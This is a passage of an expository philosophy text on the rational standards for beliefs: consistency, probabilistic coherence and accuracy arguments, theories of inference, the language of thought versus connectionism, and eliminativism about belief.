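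Checking sentences for consistency often takes a great deal of computation. The textbook method is a truth table, which has one row for each way of assigning true or false to the simple propositions in the sentences. The sentences are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. A table for N propositions has 2ᴺ rows, according to a University of Miami course page. For 100 propositions, that is about 10³⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

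There are quicker methods. Computer scientists call the general problem satisfiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of checking whether the requirements for a conference timetable are consistent. Programs routinely solve very large problems of this kind, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

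Cherniak's 1983 argument relied on human memory instead. According to the psychology he drew on, people can keep only about six items in short-term memory, and each fades within half a minute unless they rehearse it. Everything else is in long-term memory, where beliefs are more or less inactive. People can compare two beliefs only if they call both to mind. Suppose someone has 10,000 beliefs, which is surely too few, and can compare one pair a second. Checking every pair would take her about a year and seven months without sleep, and she still wouldn't catch an inconsistency like Lewis's, which involves three beliefs. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than 5,000 years.

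So people need a way to recall the right beliefs without searching through all of them. Cherniak thinks that memory must be organised by subject, like a filing system, and that this explains some very stupid mistakes. A man wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he lights a match and looks inside. He knows that flames ignite petrol, but he has filed this under ways of starting fires, and he is thinking about ways of getting more light. Experts make the same kind of mistake. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. They treated the spots as a laboratory nuisance and didn't ask whether the mould was releasing something that stopped the bacteria.

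Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality". A person whose memory had no files could hardly ever find the belief she needed, while a person with too many small files would miss nearly every connection between her beliefs. He claims only that some division is necessary, not that human memory has struck the best balance. His argument doesn't apply to every finite mind, since he allows that a creature with few enough beliefs and a fast enough search could check all of them.

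Cherniak does require some consistency, because if a creature never removed any inconsistencies, we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs. He also holds people to a higher standard for the beliefs they currently have in mind. The psychologist William McGuire had found that merely asking people to state related opinions tends to make the opinions more consistent. Cherniak requires a rational creature to have only some logical abilities. *The Universality of Logic* argues that this leaves too much to psychology, because every rational creature has certain logical abilities, no matter what a theory says it finds difficult. It is indeed hard to imagine somebody who believed that it was cold and wet, had this clearly in mind, and couldn't work out that it was wet.

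All this excuses people who haven't noticed an inconsistency, but the historian has noticed hers. Cherniak tells her that her beliefs are almost certainly inconsistent already, so she loses little by adding the one stated in her preface. That is not a very good reason by itself, because one inconsistency doesn't excuse another. He also gives a better reason, which is that the preface is probably true.

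### Belief in compartments

Lewis said that his beliefs about Princeton were in fragments. He relied on different fragments in different situations, and no fragment contained all three beliefs. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

Cherniak held that someone with divided memory still has one large set of beliefs, which may be inconsistent. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that she has several sets, each of them consistent. Stalnaker wanted this because he modelled a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds that might be the actual one, given what she believes. She believes that it is raining if it is raining in every world in the set. But there is no possible world in which all three of Lewis's beliefs are true, so if he held them together, his set of worlds would be empty. It would then be trivially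 true that Princeton is on the Moon in every world in the set, and the model would count Lewis as believing that and everything else. Dividing his beliefs into two or more consistent sets avoids this problem. Those who think that beliefs are like maps need something similar, because one map can't easily show a street running in two directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that having several maps creates complications, such as duplicated information and the need to relate the maps to one another.

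The proposal is empty unless there is a way to tell fragments apart besides looking for inconsistencies. If we posit a new fragment whenever someone contradicts himself, every fragment will be consistent. But there can be independent evidence. If Lewis had always given one set of directions when he set out from the station and a conflicting set when he set out from his office, that would be a good reason to say he had two maps of the town.

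Dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't resolve the preface paradox. In Stalnaker's model, anyone who believes several things within one fragment also believes their conjunction, because the conjunction is true in every world where each of them is true. If the historian's 100 claims are in the same fragment, she believes within that fragment that her book contains no errors, which has a probability of only 0.37. Putting each claim in its own fragment would avoid this, but she thought about the claims together when she wrote the book.

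### Coherent credences

Credences have a standard of their own that corresponds to consistency. A set of credences is probabilistically coherent if it obeys the laws of probability:

- The credence in any logical truth is 1, and in any contradiction 0.
- If X and Y can't both be true, the credence in "X or Y" is the credence in X plus the credence in Y.

It follows that someone's credences in *p* and in not-*p* must add up to 1, which researchers can easily check in people and in language models. It also follows that nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

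Coherence, like consistency, doesn't guarantee accuracy. Credences of 0.99 that Sydney is Australia's capital and 0.01 that it isn't are coherent but inaccurate. The historian's credences are also coherent, so the preface paradox doesn't arise for credences.

The older argument for coherence is that incoherent credences can lead to a sure loss of money. Suppose that Anna has a credence of 0.6 in *p* and also 0.6 in not-*p*. She should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that is worth £1 if *p* is true, and another 60p for one that is worth £1 if *p* is false. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not *p* is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed arguments of this kind in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce tried to show that Anna's credences are flawed even if she never bets, because other credences would be more accurate whether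 or not *p* is true.

His argument depends on a measure of inaccuracy. One such measure is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth. The results below add the scores for *p* and not-*p*, so a lower total means greater accuracy.

| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
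| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 do better than Anna's in both columns, so philosophers say that they *dominate* hers. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 don't dominate hers, because they do worse if *p* is false, but no other credences dominate them.

We can see why this happens by plotting each pair of credences as a point on a graph. Someone who knew that *p* was true would be at (1, 0), and someone who knew that it was false would be at (0, 1). The coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between those two. Anna is off the line, at (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there takes her closer to both ends. The move is at right angles to the line, and its squared length is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end therefore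 falls by 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50.

### The general theorem

The result holds for any finite set of propositions, provided that the measure of inaccuracy meets two conditions. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump. It must also be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others would. (The forecaster who does best to announce her real credence in rain is relying on this property.) Then:

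- for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set dominates it;
- no set of credences dominates a coherent one, or even ties with it in some cases and beats it in the rest.

We need a principle about choice to conclude from this that people ought to be coherent. Philosophers use the principle that it is irrational to hold one set of credences if another set dominates it and nothing dominates that other set.

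Whether incoherent credences are dominated depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If inaccuracy were the plain distance from the truth, Anna would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so would someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences in *p* and not-*p* would dominate any other. Joyce defended strict propriety in 2009 by arguing that for any coherent credences there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. Under a measure that wasn't strictly proper, someone with those credences would sometimes regard others as at least as good, and so be free to adopt them. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument. Joyce's argument assumes that coherent credences can be rational, but not that incoherent ones can't be, so it isn't simply circular.

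Aaron Bronfman pointed out that different replacements may dominate someone's credences on different strictly proper measures, and that a replacement which dominates on one measure may risk a terrible score on another. She may then have no clearly better replacement. This problem doesn't arise for Anna if the measure treats *p* and not-*p* alike. Her total score is then the same whether *p* is true or false, and it is twice the score that someone with a credence of 0.5 in *p* would expect from a credence of 0.6. By strict propriety, that person expects a better score from 0.5, so credences of 0.5 in both *p* and not-*p* dominate Anna's on every strictly proper measure of this kind.

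Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose Anna knows that *p* has a 60 per cent chance of being true. Then her credence of 0.6 in *p* is right, yet by the Brier score every pair that dominates hers has a different credence in *p*. It would be strange to tell her to ignore what she knows for the sake of accuracy. But the argument shows only that her credences are faulty taken together, not that she should move to 0.5. She can correct the fault from the same evidence, since a 60 per cent chance of *p* is a 40 per cent chance of not-*p*.

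Sometimes a person's credences affect the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether *p* is true. If a woman has the incoherent credences of 0.8 in *p* and 0.1 in not-*p*, he makes *p* true, and her Brier score is 0.05, where lower is better. If she has any other credences, he makes *p* false when her credence in it is above 0.5 and true when it isn't. The best score she can then get with coherent credences is 0.50. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that she should be incoherent here, and limit the argument to cases where a person's credences don't influence what they are about. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein disagree. They think a credence, unlike an action, is supposed to fit the world, so you can't defend a credence by pointing out that having it changes the world to match.

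A person can also lower their Brier score by having fewer opinions. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in *p* and no view about not-*p* scores 0.25, half as much as someone with 0.5 in each. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because someone whose only opinion is complete confidence in a single logical truth then gets the best average. The theorem avoids this by comparing credences in the same propositions, but it doesn't determine which questions a person should have opinions about.

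Finally, coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. If Anna can't tell whether a formula with 100 letters is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5 seems sensible. But if the formula is a logical truth, her credence is incoherent, and a credence of 1 would have been more accurate in every possible world. She may have no feasible way of finding this out. Following a suggestion by Ian Hacking, Pettigrew has explored what the accuracy argument supports for people who don't know all the logical facts. If we also compare how accurate credences would be in possibilities that Anna hasn't yet ruled out, her 0.5 can be reasonable until she works out the answer.

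## Reasoning as a sequence of contentful states

A woman wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She also believes that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Boghossian (2012) uses a similar example in *What is inference?* to ask what it is to infer something. According to the representational theory of mind, the woman has gone through three states whose contents have the form *p*, *if p then q*, and *q*, a pattern logicians call modus ponens. Consistency is a standard for the beliefs she has at one time, but an inference takes her from some beliefs to another, so it needs standards of its own.

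### How shapes can preserve truth

Modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. This truth table uses logicians' simplest reading of "if", in which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second is false.

| *p* | *q* | If *p* then *q* |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The premises *p* and *if p then q* are both true only in the top row, and *q* is true there too. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where all its premises are. A rule of inference is sound if every step it permits is valid. Someone who starts from truths and uses only sound rules will never reach a falsehood, however many steps she takes, because each step adds another truth.

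A machine can apply modus ponens without access to what the symbols mean. Suppose it is built to write the string of marks Y whenever its tape contains both a string X and a string made up of "if", X, "then" and Y. It only has to compare marks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), describe a simpler machine, which writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. It can apply the same rule to longer expressions, writing "(AvBvC)" when "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)" appears.

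Fodor thought Turing's machines solved an old puzzle. Physical processes depend on physical properties such as shape and charge, but whether one thought supports another depends on what they mean, and it is hard to see how a meaning could make a neuron fire. Symbols connect the two, because they have both a shape and a meaning. Smithies quotes Fodor's 1987 description of a machine that does nothing to symbols except alter their shapes, yet turns one into another only if the propositions they express are suitably related, as the premises and conclusion of a valid argument are. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929 that, in first-order logic, which covers words like "not", "if", "all" and "some", rules about the shapes of symbols are enough to derive every conclusion that follows from a set of premises.

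The guarantee holds only if each shape keeps the same meaning throughout. Peter, the opera fan whose word "Pavarotti" refers to two different singers, reasons from two truths to a falsehood in a pattern that looks valid. Much good reasoning also doesn't depend on form in this way. A detective looking for the best explanation of some clues has to judge how well each one fits with everything else she believes. Fodor himself came to doubt that a process responding only to the shapes of a few symbols could do this.

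### When one thought merely follows another

Smithies objects that we could apparently build Fodor's machine without building a thinker capable of genuine inference. Having the right contents in the right order is certainly not enough for inference. Suppose a man thinks that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet. Then a falling branch hits his head, and the blow makes him think that the streets are wet. He didn't infer this conclusion, even though it follows from his premises.

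Boghossian argues that inference also requires more than the premises causing the conclusion. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which makes him believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helps cause the last, but only indirectly. In Boghossian's own example, the causation is direct. Whenever a certain depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but Boghossian says that he doesn't infer the second thought from the first. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, finds the case underdescribed, since the man may well be inferring the second thought from a further one, such as that his having fun is an anomaly.

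Association contrasts more clearly with reasoning. Someone who notices that the sky is getting dark may remember that she needs lightbulbs just because she associates darkness with light. Siegel says she is responding to the concept of darkness, not to the information that it is dark. If she associates salt with pepper, any thought about salt can bring on any thought about pepper, whatever she believes about either.

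Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* adds a test for distinguishing inference from association. If a woman learned that bananas are really red, and that she had been the victim of an elaborate prank, she would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But suppose a strange experiment had made her associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun. Convincing her that the two are unrelated wouldn't break the association. To break it, someone would have to repeatedly present her with one without the other, which psychologists call extinction.

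A sequence of thoughts can follow a rule and still be invalid. Affirming the consequent is the pattern *if p then q*, *q*, so *p*. A man who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained reasons this way, and he may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry might have just gone past. In that case, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A machine could apply this rule perfectly every time. The man has still made an inference, though a bad one, so we can't define inference as whatever preserves truth. Written reasoning by language models also raises the question of whether earlier steps produce later ones or merely come before them.

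### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's answer is close to Fodor's machine. A transition from one state to another is an inference, they say, if

- both states have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does,
- a rule built into the system takes the first state to the second because of their structures, and
- nothing else intervenes to produce the second state.

They call these "bare inferential transitions". A rule is built into a system if, whenever a representation fits the rule's first half, the system goes on to produce one that fits its second half, unless something such as a shortage of memory or an injury interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule. In their example of an injury, a blow to the head makes a man go from two ordinary premises to the thought that Bob Dylan is Jesus. A sceptic could claim that he has followed a strange rule that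 covers blows to the head. They reply that the blow interrupted the rule he follows, because the explanation lies in what it did to his neurons, below the level of psychology.

One of the experiments they cite, by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, suggests that people apply such rules unconsciously. The researchers showed people a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds, and then *p* for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they weren't aware of seeing it. This made *q* easier to process, but flashing *q* instead did not make *p* easier. If the conditional had only created an association between *p* and *q*, one would expect it to work in both directions. A critic could say that people learned the order from reading *p* before *q*, though a one-way association of that kind would be less familiar.

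Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss a student who goes through a degrading initiation to join a fraternity. He tends to like the fraternity more than someone who joined a similar one without an ordeal. Association should make him like it less, because it links the fraternity with a bad experience. They suggest that he starts from two beliefs, that he isn't stupid and that he would be stupid to suffer for a mediocre fraternity, and infers that this one is excellent. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, which is what we should expect if it depends on the first belief.

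Some inferences seem to depend on meaning rather than structure, such as "the apple is red, so it is coloured". "X is Y, so X is Z" can't be a built-in rule, because anyone who thought of an apple as red would then go on to think of it as everything else she could imagine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that someone who makes the apple inference either uses the further premise that whatever is red is coloured, and so applies modus ponens, or merely associates the two ideas. If she merely associates them, their account predicts that extinction should be able to break the link.

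### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian thinks that built-in rules don't account for the thinker's role in reasoning. A person reasons, he says, to work out what her other beliefs support. He therefore proposes the Taking Condition, on which a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. The man hit by the branch fails this condition, and so does the depressive as Boghossian imagines him.

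The condition explains two other things. A mathematician should be upset to hear that one of her inferences isn't valid, but a scientist may not mind, as long as his evidence makes his conclusion probable. They seem to differ in how they take the premises to bear on the conclusion. It also seems impossible for an ordinary person to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. According to Boghossian, this is because she can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without going through the proof.

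What "taking" consists in is a harder question. The obvious suggestion is that the woman with the boots has a further belief, that if her premises are true then the streets are wet. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows what goes wrong if this belief has to be one of her premises. The Tortoise picks out two claims from a proof in geometry, and asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts both:

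- (A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to some third thing.

Achilles has to make the Tortoise accept (Z), that the two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise doesn't yet accept (C), that if premises A and B are true, Z must be true. When Achilles asks it to accept C, it does, but it still doesn't accept Z because it hasn't yet granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

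The usual lesson is that a reasoner can't apply a rule just by adding it as another premise. A machine with a million conditionals on its tape but no instruction for using them would never write anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress by building some rules into the system, but Boghossian can't do the same, because he wants to explain what the thinker herself does. He could say that her belief that the premises support the conclusion stays in the background and isn't a premise. But the conclusion presumably isn't based on a background belief, and Boghossian set out to explain what it is for a conclusion to be based on a belief. The belief may also be too sophisticated for some reasoners. Boghossian imagines a child playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle by a tree and thinks that she wouldn't have left it there if she were behind the tree, so she must be behind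 the hedge. The child is reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one claim supporting another.

Boghossian prefers the view that inferring is following a rule. Someone who follows a rule of answering emails at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to include a kind of taking. But she follows the rule by inferring, from what it requires and the fact that an email has arrived, that she must answer it. If every inference involves following a rule and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody could ever begin. Explaining rule-following by dispositions would avoid this regress, but Boghossian thinks it would abandon the idea that rules guide us. He ends by treating rule-following as unanalysable, and admits that this may make reasoning as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

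### Doing without the Taking Condition

This is a lot to accept, and several philosophers refuse to accept it. Wright (2012) argues for dropping the condition, and points out that people can infer from propositions they merely suppose, or even think false. Boghossian says that his account extends to those cases. Broome (2012) points out that people also reason from intentions. Someone who intends to catch a train may reason her way to an intention to leave now without thinking that the proposition that she will catch the train supports the proposition that she will leave now.

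Siegel objects that people often don't know what they are inferring from. In one of her examples, someone in a queue at the post office comes to think that the clerk is kind. She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling the parcels, but she couldn't say so. Her judgement can still be well or badly founded, depending on whether those features are a good sign of kindness, and Siegel regards this dependence as the mark of inference.

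A defender of the Taking Condition might say that the woman takes *some* features or other to support her conclusion. Siegel replies that this thought is too vague to explain why the woman reached her conclusion, since she was responding to particular features. The defender might instead say that the woman unconsciously takes those particular features to support it. Siegel doubts that this adds anything to saying that she responds to them. Siegel proposes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information. She illustrates it with contrasts and does not try to define it, so she says less than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do about how inference works.

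Boghossian did notice a real kind of absurdity, which would arise if the woman with the boots said, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but its having rained is no reason to think so." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) holds that a theory of inference should explain this kind of absurdity, but rejects the Taking Condition as a requirement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account can accommodate the absurdity too. They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in her published work but whose mind still applies it. She gets from the premises to the conclusion as everyone else does, but wouldn't endorse the step. Most people would endorse it, meaning that they are disposed to think "it rained, therefore the streets are wet". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call steps endorsed in this way "rich" inferences.

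It seems best to accept both kinds. In later work, Boghossian himself says that a quick inference like the one about the rain apparently involves no separate state of taking. The condition is more plausible for deliberate reasoning in which a person asks whether one thing follows from another.

### How to judge a sequence

We can judge a sequence of thoughts by whether its members are true, whether its steps are valid and whether the whole is consistent. These can come apart:

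| Sequence | Members | Step | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish. If whales are fish, they have gills. So whales have gills. | Two are false | Valid | Consistent |
| Paris is in France. If Paris is in Belgium, it is in Europe. So Paris is in Europe. | All true | Invalid | Consistent |
| The shop is open. It is Sunday. If it is Sunday, the shop is not open. So the shop is not open. | At least one is false | Valid | Inconsistent |

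Someone who goes through the first sequence has reasoned well from a false belief, so she needs better information about whales. In the second, she has reached a truth by luck. The third contains a valid step, but she can't go on believing everything in it.

Logic alone doesn't settle what she should do about the third sequence. She might use modus ponens to conclude that the shop is shut, or she might see customers walking in and give up her belief that it always closes on Sundays. As Boghossian notes, following Gilbert Harman, reasoning can lead people to give up beliefs as well as to add them. Consistency also applies only to what a person accepts at one time. Someone who believes that the shop is open and then changes her mind has had two thoughts that can't both be true, but she hasn't contradicted herself.

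A reasoner's attitude to her premises also affects what we can criticise. When she merely supposes a premise, as in the proof about the square root of 2, we can criticise only her steps. Reasoning that aims at probability, like the scientist's, should be judged by how strongly the premises support the conclusion, not by validity.

### Why thoughts might have parts

A rule like modus ponens can apply to thoughts only if they have a structure the rule can operate on. According to the language of thought hypothesis, thoughts are built from symbols much as sentences are built from words. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended this "classical" view against connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks.

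They compare two ways of inferring A from A&B. In a simple network, one node stands for A&B and is connected to another that stands for A, so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. The label "A&B" has "A" as a part, but the node it labels does not. The labels do no work, and the network would behave in the same way if we swapped them. On a classical machine's tape, by contrast, the expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and changing the expression changes what the machine does. (Some philosophers have gone further and argued that such networks contain no beliefs at all, but Fodor and Pylyshyn count connectionists as allies on the existence of representations.)

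Their best-known argument appeals to systematicity, the fact that being able to think some thoughts goes with being able to think others:

1. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. If these thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, this is what we should expect.
3. If each thought were a separate node, it would be an accident, since a network could easily have one node and lack the other.
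4. So thoughts probably have parts that the mind can rearrange.

The same goes for inference. Someone who can infer that John left from "John left and Mary stayed" can make the same kind of inference about anybody else. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book might be able to say one sentence but not a similar one, whereas someone who knows the language can say both.

Systematicity doesn't show that thoughts are like sentences, because a map with movable pins that can show a church north of a pub can also show the pub north of the church. Nor does it show that the brain isn't a neural network, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a classical machine. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge to connectionists as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing a language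 of thought isn't an alternative to a language of thought.

### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested that a concept such as *cup* is a pattern of activity over many small features, one of which might be *has a handle*. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that these features aren't parts of the concept in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". Every cup of that kind has a handle, but that doesn't make *has a handle* part of the concept *cup* in this sense.

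Smolensky's later proposal, which he published in 1990, is a better answer. It represents both people and roles as lists of numbers, and combines them by multiplication. Here is a tiny example that leaves out the verb. Let John be (3, 1) and Mary (1, 2), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and that of loved one (1, −1). Multiplying each of a person's numbers by each of a role's numbers gives

John as lover: (3, 3, 1, 1)
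Mary as loved one: (1, −1, 2, −2)

Adding these together gives (4, 2, 3, −1), the activity of four nodes that represents John loving Mary. Swapping the roles gives (4, −2, 3, 1) for Mary loving John. The lover in the first pattern can be recovered by adding the numbers in each pair, (4, 2) and (3, −1), and halving the results, which gives (3, 1), the pattern for John. Subtracting the second number in each pair from the first and halving gives (1, 2), the pattern for Mary. The network can therefore treat the two thoughts differently, and can represent either if it can represent the other, although John's pattern doesn't appear in any of the nodes.

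Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that although we can recover John's pattern from the four numbers, the pattern isn't actually there, so it can't cause anything. This seems too strict, because the four numbers are there, they depend on who loves whom, and later parts of the network can respond to that. Their more serious objection is that nothing about neural networks in general requires them to use Smolensky's scheme, so the scheme shows that a network can be systematic but doesn't explain why human minds always are. But Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that the classical view has the same problem, because a symbol system could have a rule that allowed "John" only as a subject. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks offered in answer to the challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether they met it.

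Later experiments partly support both sides, because they show that networks can learn to be systematic but aren't automatically so. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into actions. Networks that had learned "jump" only on its own, but had seen other verbs in many combinations, almost always failed at commands such as "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented words, and it then combined new words about as well as people did.

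### The language of thought today

In 2023 Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum adapted Fodor's slogan and called the language of thought "the best game in town". They argue that much of thought and perception uses representations with a cluster of language-like properties, though they accept that minds may also use images, associations and something like neural networks. Such representations have separate parts, and a part such as JOHN stays the same whether John loves or is loved. They also apply predicates to things, contain logical words such as "not" and "or", can serve in many kinds of inference, and have abstract contents.

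The case rests on systematicity and on evidence from several fields. For example, people keeping track of an object they have seen may forget its colour but remember its shape, which suggests that they store the two as separate parts. Some evidence comes from infants too young to talk. In an experiment by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, one-year-olds saw two objects whose tops looked the same. A cup then scooped up one of them from behind a screen, with only its top showing. When the other object came into view, the infants could have worked out by elimination what was in the cup, and they looked longer if it turned out to hold the wrong object.

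Ned Block replied that the findings about objects concern what people hold in memory after seeing something, and that perception itself is more like a picture. Jean-Rémy Hochmann argued that there is still no convincing evidence that infants have separate symbols for abstract relations. An infant could also pass the cup test without a symbol for "or", for instance by imagining one of the objects in the cup and changing her mind when that object appears elsewhere.

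## Arguments that there is no inner content to judge

Psychologists who disagree about whether infants have a symbol for "or" mostly agree that infants have inner states with content. Without such states, nothing in an infant's head could be wrong about what is in a cup. Some philosophers think that infants, or all of us, lack inner states with content. These philosophers differ in what they deny, and some would still allow that an inner state can be accurate.

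### Is belief like phlogiston?

Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and other attitudes. Eliminativism is the view that those attitudes don't exist. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives the best-known argument for it:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory.
2. It has failed as a theory.
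3. When a theory fails badly enough, the things it posits probably don't exist.
4. So there are probably no beliefs or desires.

To support the first premise, Churchland compares a rule of folk psychology with the gas law. The rule is that someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. The gas law is that a quantity of gas at a given pressure and volume will have a certain temperature, barring very high pressure or density. Churchland thinks the two are alike except that the rule relies on relations between propositions and the gas law on relations between numbers.

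Folk psychology can't explain why people sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness, how a fielder catches a ball on the run, or how babies learn anything before they can talk. Churchland thinks we are hardly better at explaining each other than Sophocles was. Folk psychology has also lost ground over the centuries, since people once used it to explain storms by the anger of the wind. It has no visible connection with neuroscience. He concludes that we should take elimination seriously, but doesn't claim that anyone has proved it.

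Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, often reply that no discovery about neurons could refute folk psychology, because it describes an abstract organisation that many different materials could have. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists thought that metals shone and melted because of a spirit called mercury. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as whatever state makes things shine and melt, and declared atoms irrelevant.

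This is a good answer, but the third premise is still doubtful. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that although Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, nobody concludes that Copernicus showed they didn't exist. But Lavoisier's chemistry did eliminate phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. They admit that there is no general rule for telling these cases apart. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* adds that the failure to reduce classical genetics to molecular genetics is no reason to eliminate it. Much of Churchland's list also seems unfair, since nobody ever posited beliefs to explain sleep.

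A popular objection is that Churchland can't believe his own conclusion. He replies that a vitalist might have argued in the same way that anyone who denied the existence of vital spirit would, if right, be dead and their words meaningless. Each objection assumes the theory it is meant to defend.

Churchland accepts that brains represent things, and he treats their representations of faces as map-like. If he is right, a brain's representations can be more or less accurate even if none of them is true or false in the way a sentence is.

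### Stich and the syntactic mind

Stephen Stich attacked content from another direction in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the eliminativists of that time, but his argument is about what psychology needs and not about how badly folk psychology has done:

1. Psychology explains behaviour by its causes.
2. What a state can cause depends only on its intrinsic properties, such as the shape of a symbol.
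3. A state's content depends on other things, such as its history and surroundings.
4. So content has no part in psychological explanation.

The third premise is externalism. Fodor used similar premises to argue for narrow content, but Stich preferred to do without content. His syntactic theory of the mind keeps Fodor's inner symbols and the rules for operating on them, but drops the symbols' meanings.

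He also thought attributions of content were too vague for science. He described an old woman, Mrs T, who had lost much of her memory. When someone asked her what happened to President McKinley, she said "McKinley was assassinated", but she couldn't say whether he was dead. It is hard to say whether she believed that McKinley was assassinated. A syntactic theory doesn't need to settle this, because it only has to describe which symbols she still had and what they led her to say.

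The second premise is weaker than it looks. The cuts on a key are intrinsic to it and explain how it moves the pins in a lock. But to explain why this key opens the front door and not the back one, we have to mention the locks. Similarly, the shapes of Oscar's symbols might explain why his legs carry him to the tap, but not why he succeeds in getting water there. Dretske added that a state's history can explain why it now has the effects it does. For example, HORSE comes to make the stable boy fetch a saddle because it indicated horses during his training.

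If Stich had been right, little would remain to judge. A syntactic psychologist could report that someone's belief box contained a certain string of marks and the same string with an extra mark in front. She couldn't say that the extra mark meant "not", or that either string was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich has since changed his views on several of these issues.

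### Sixteen facts in one network

In later work with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, Stich gives the example of Inspector Clouseau, who remembers the butler saying that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is shut for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both.

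Ramsey and colleagues then describe a small neural network they trained on sixteen sentences. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". The network had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, giving 68 connections. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in the training set.

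They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of it stood for the new fact. Each weight helped to store many facts, and each fact depended on many weights. It therefore makes no sense, they say, to ask whether the network used one stored fact and not another to reach an answer. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

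1. No separate part of such a network stands for a particular proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition doesn't cause anything the network does.
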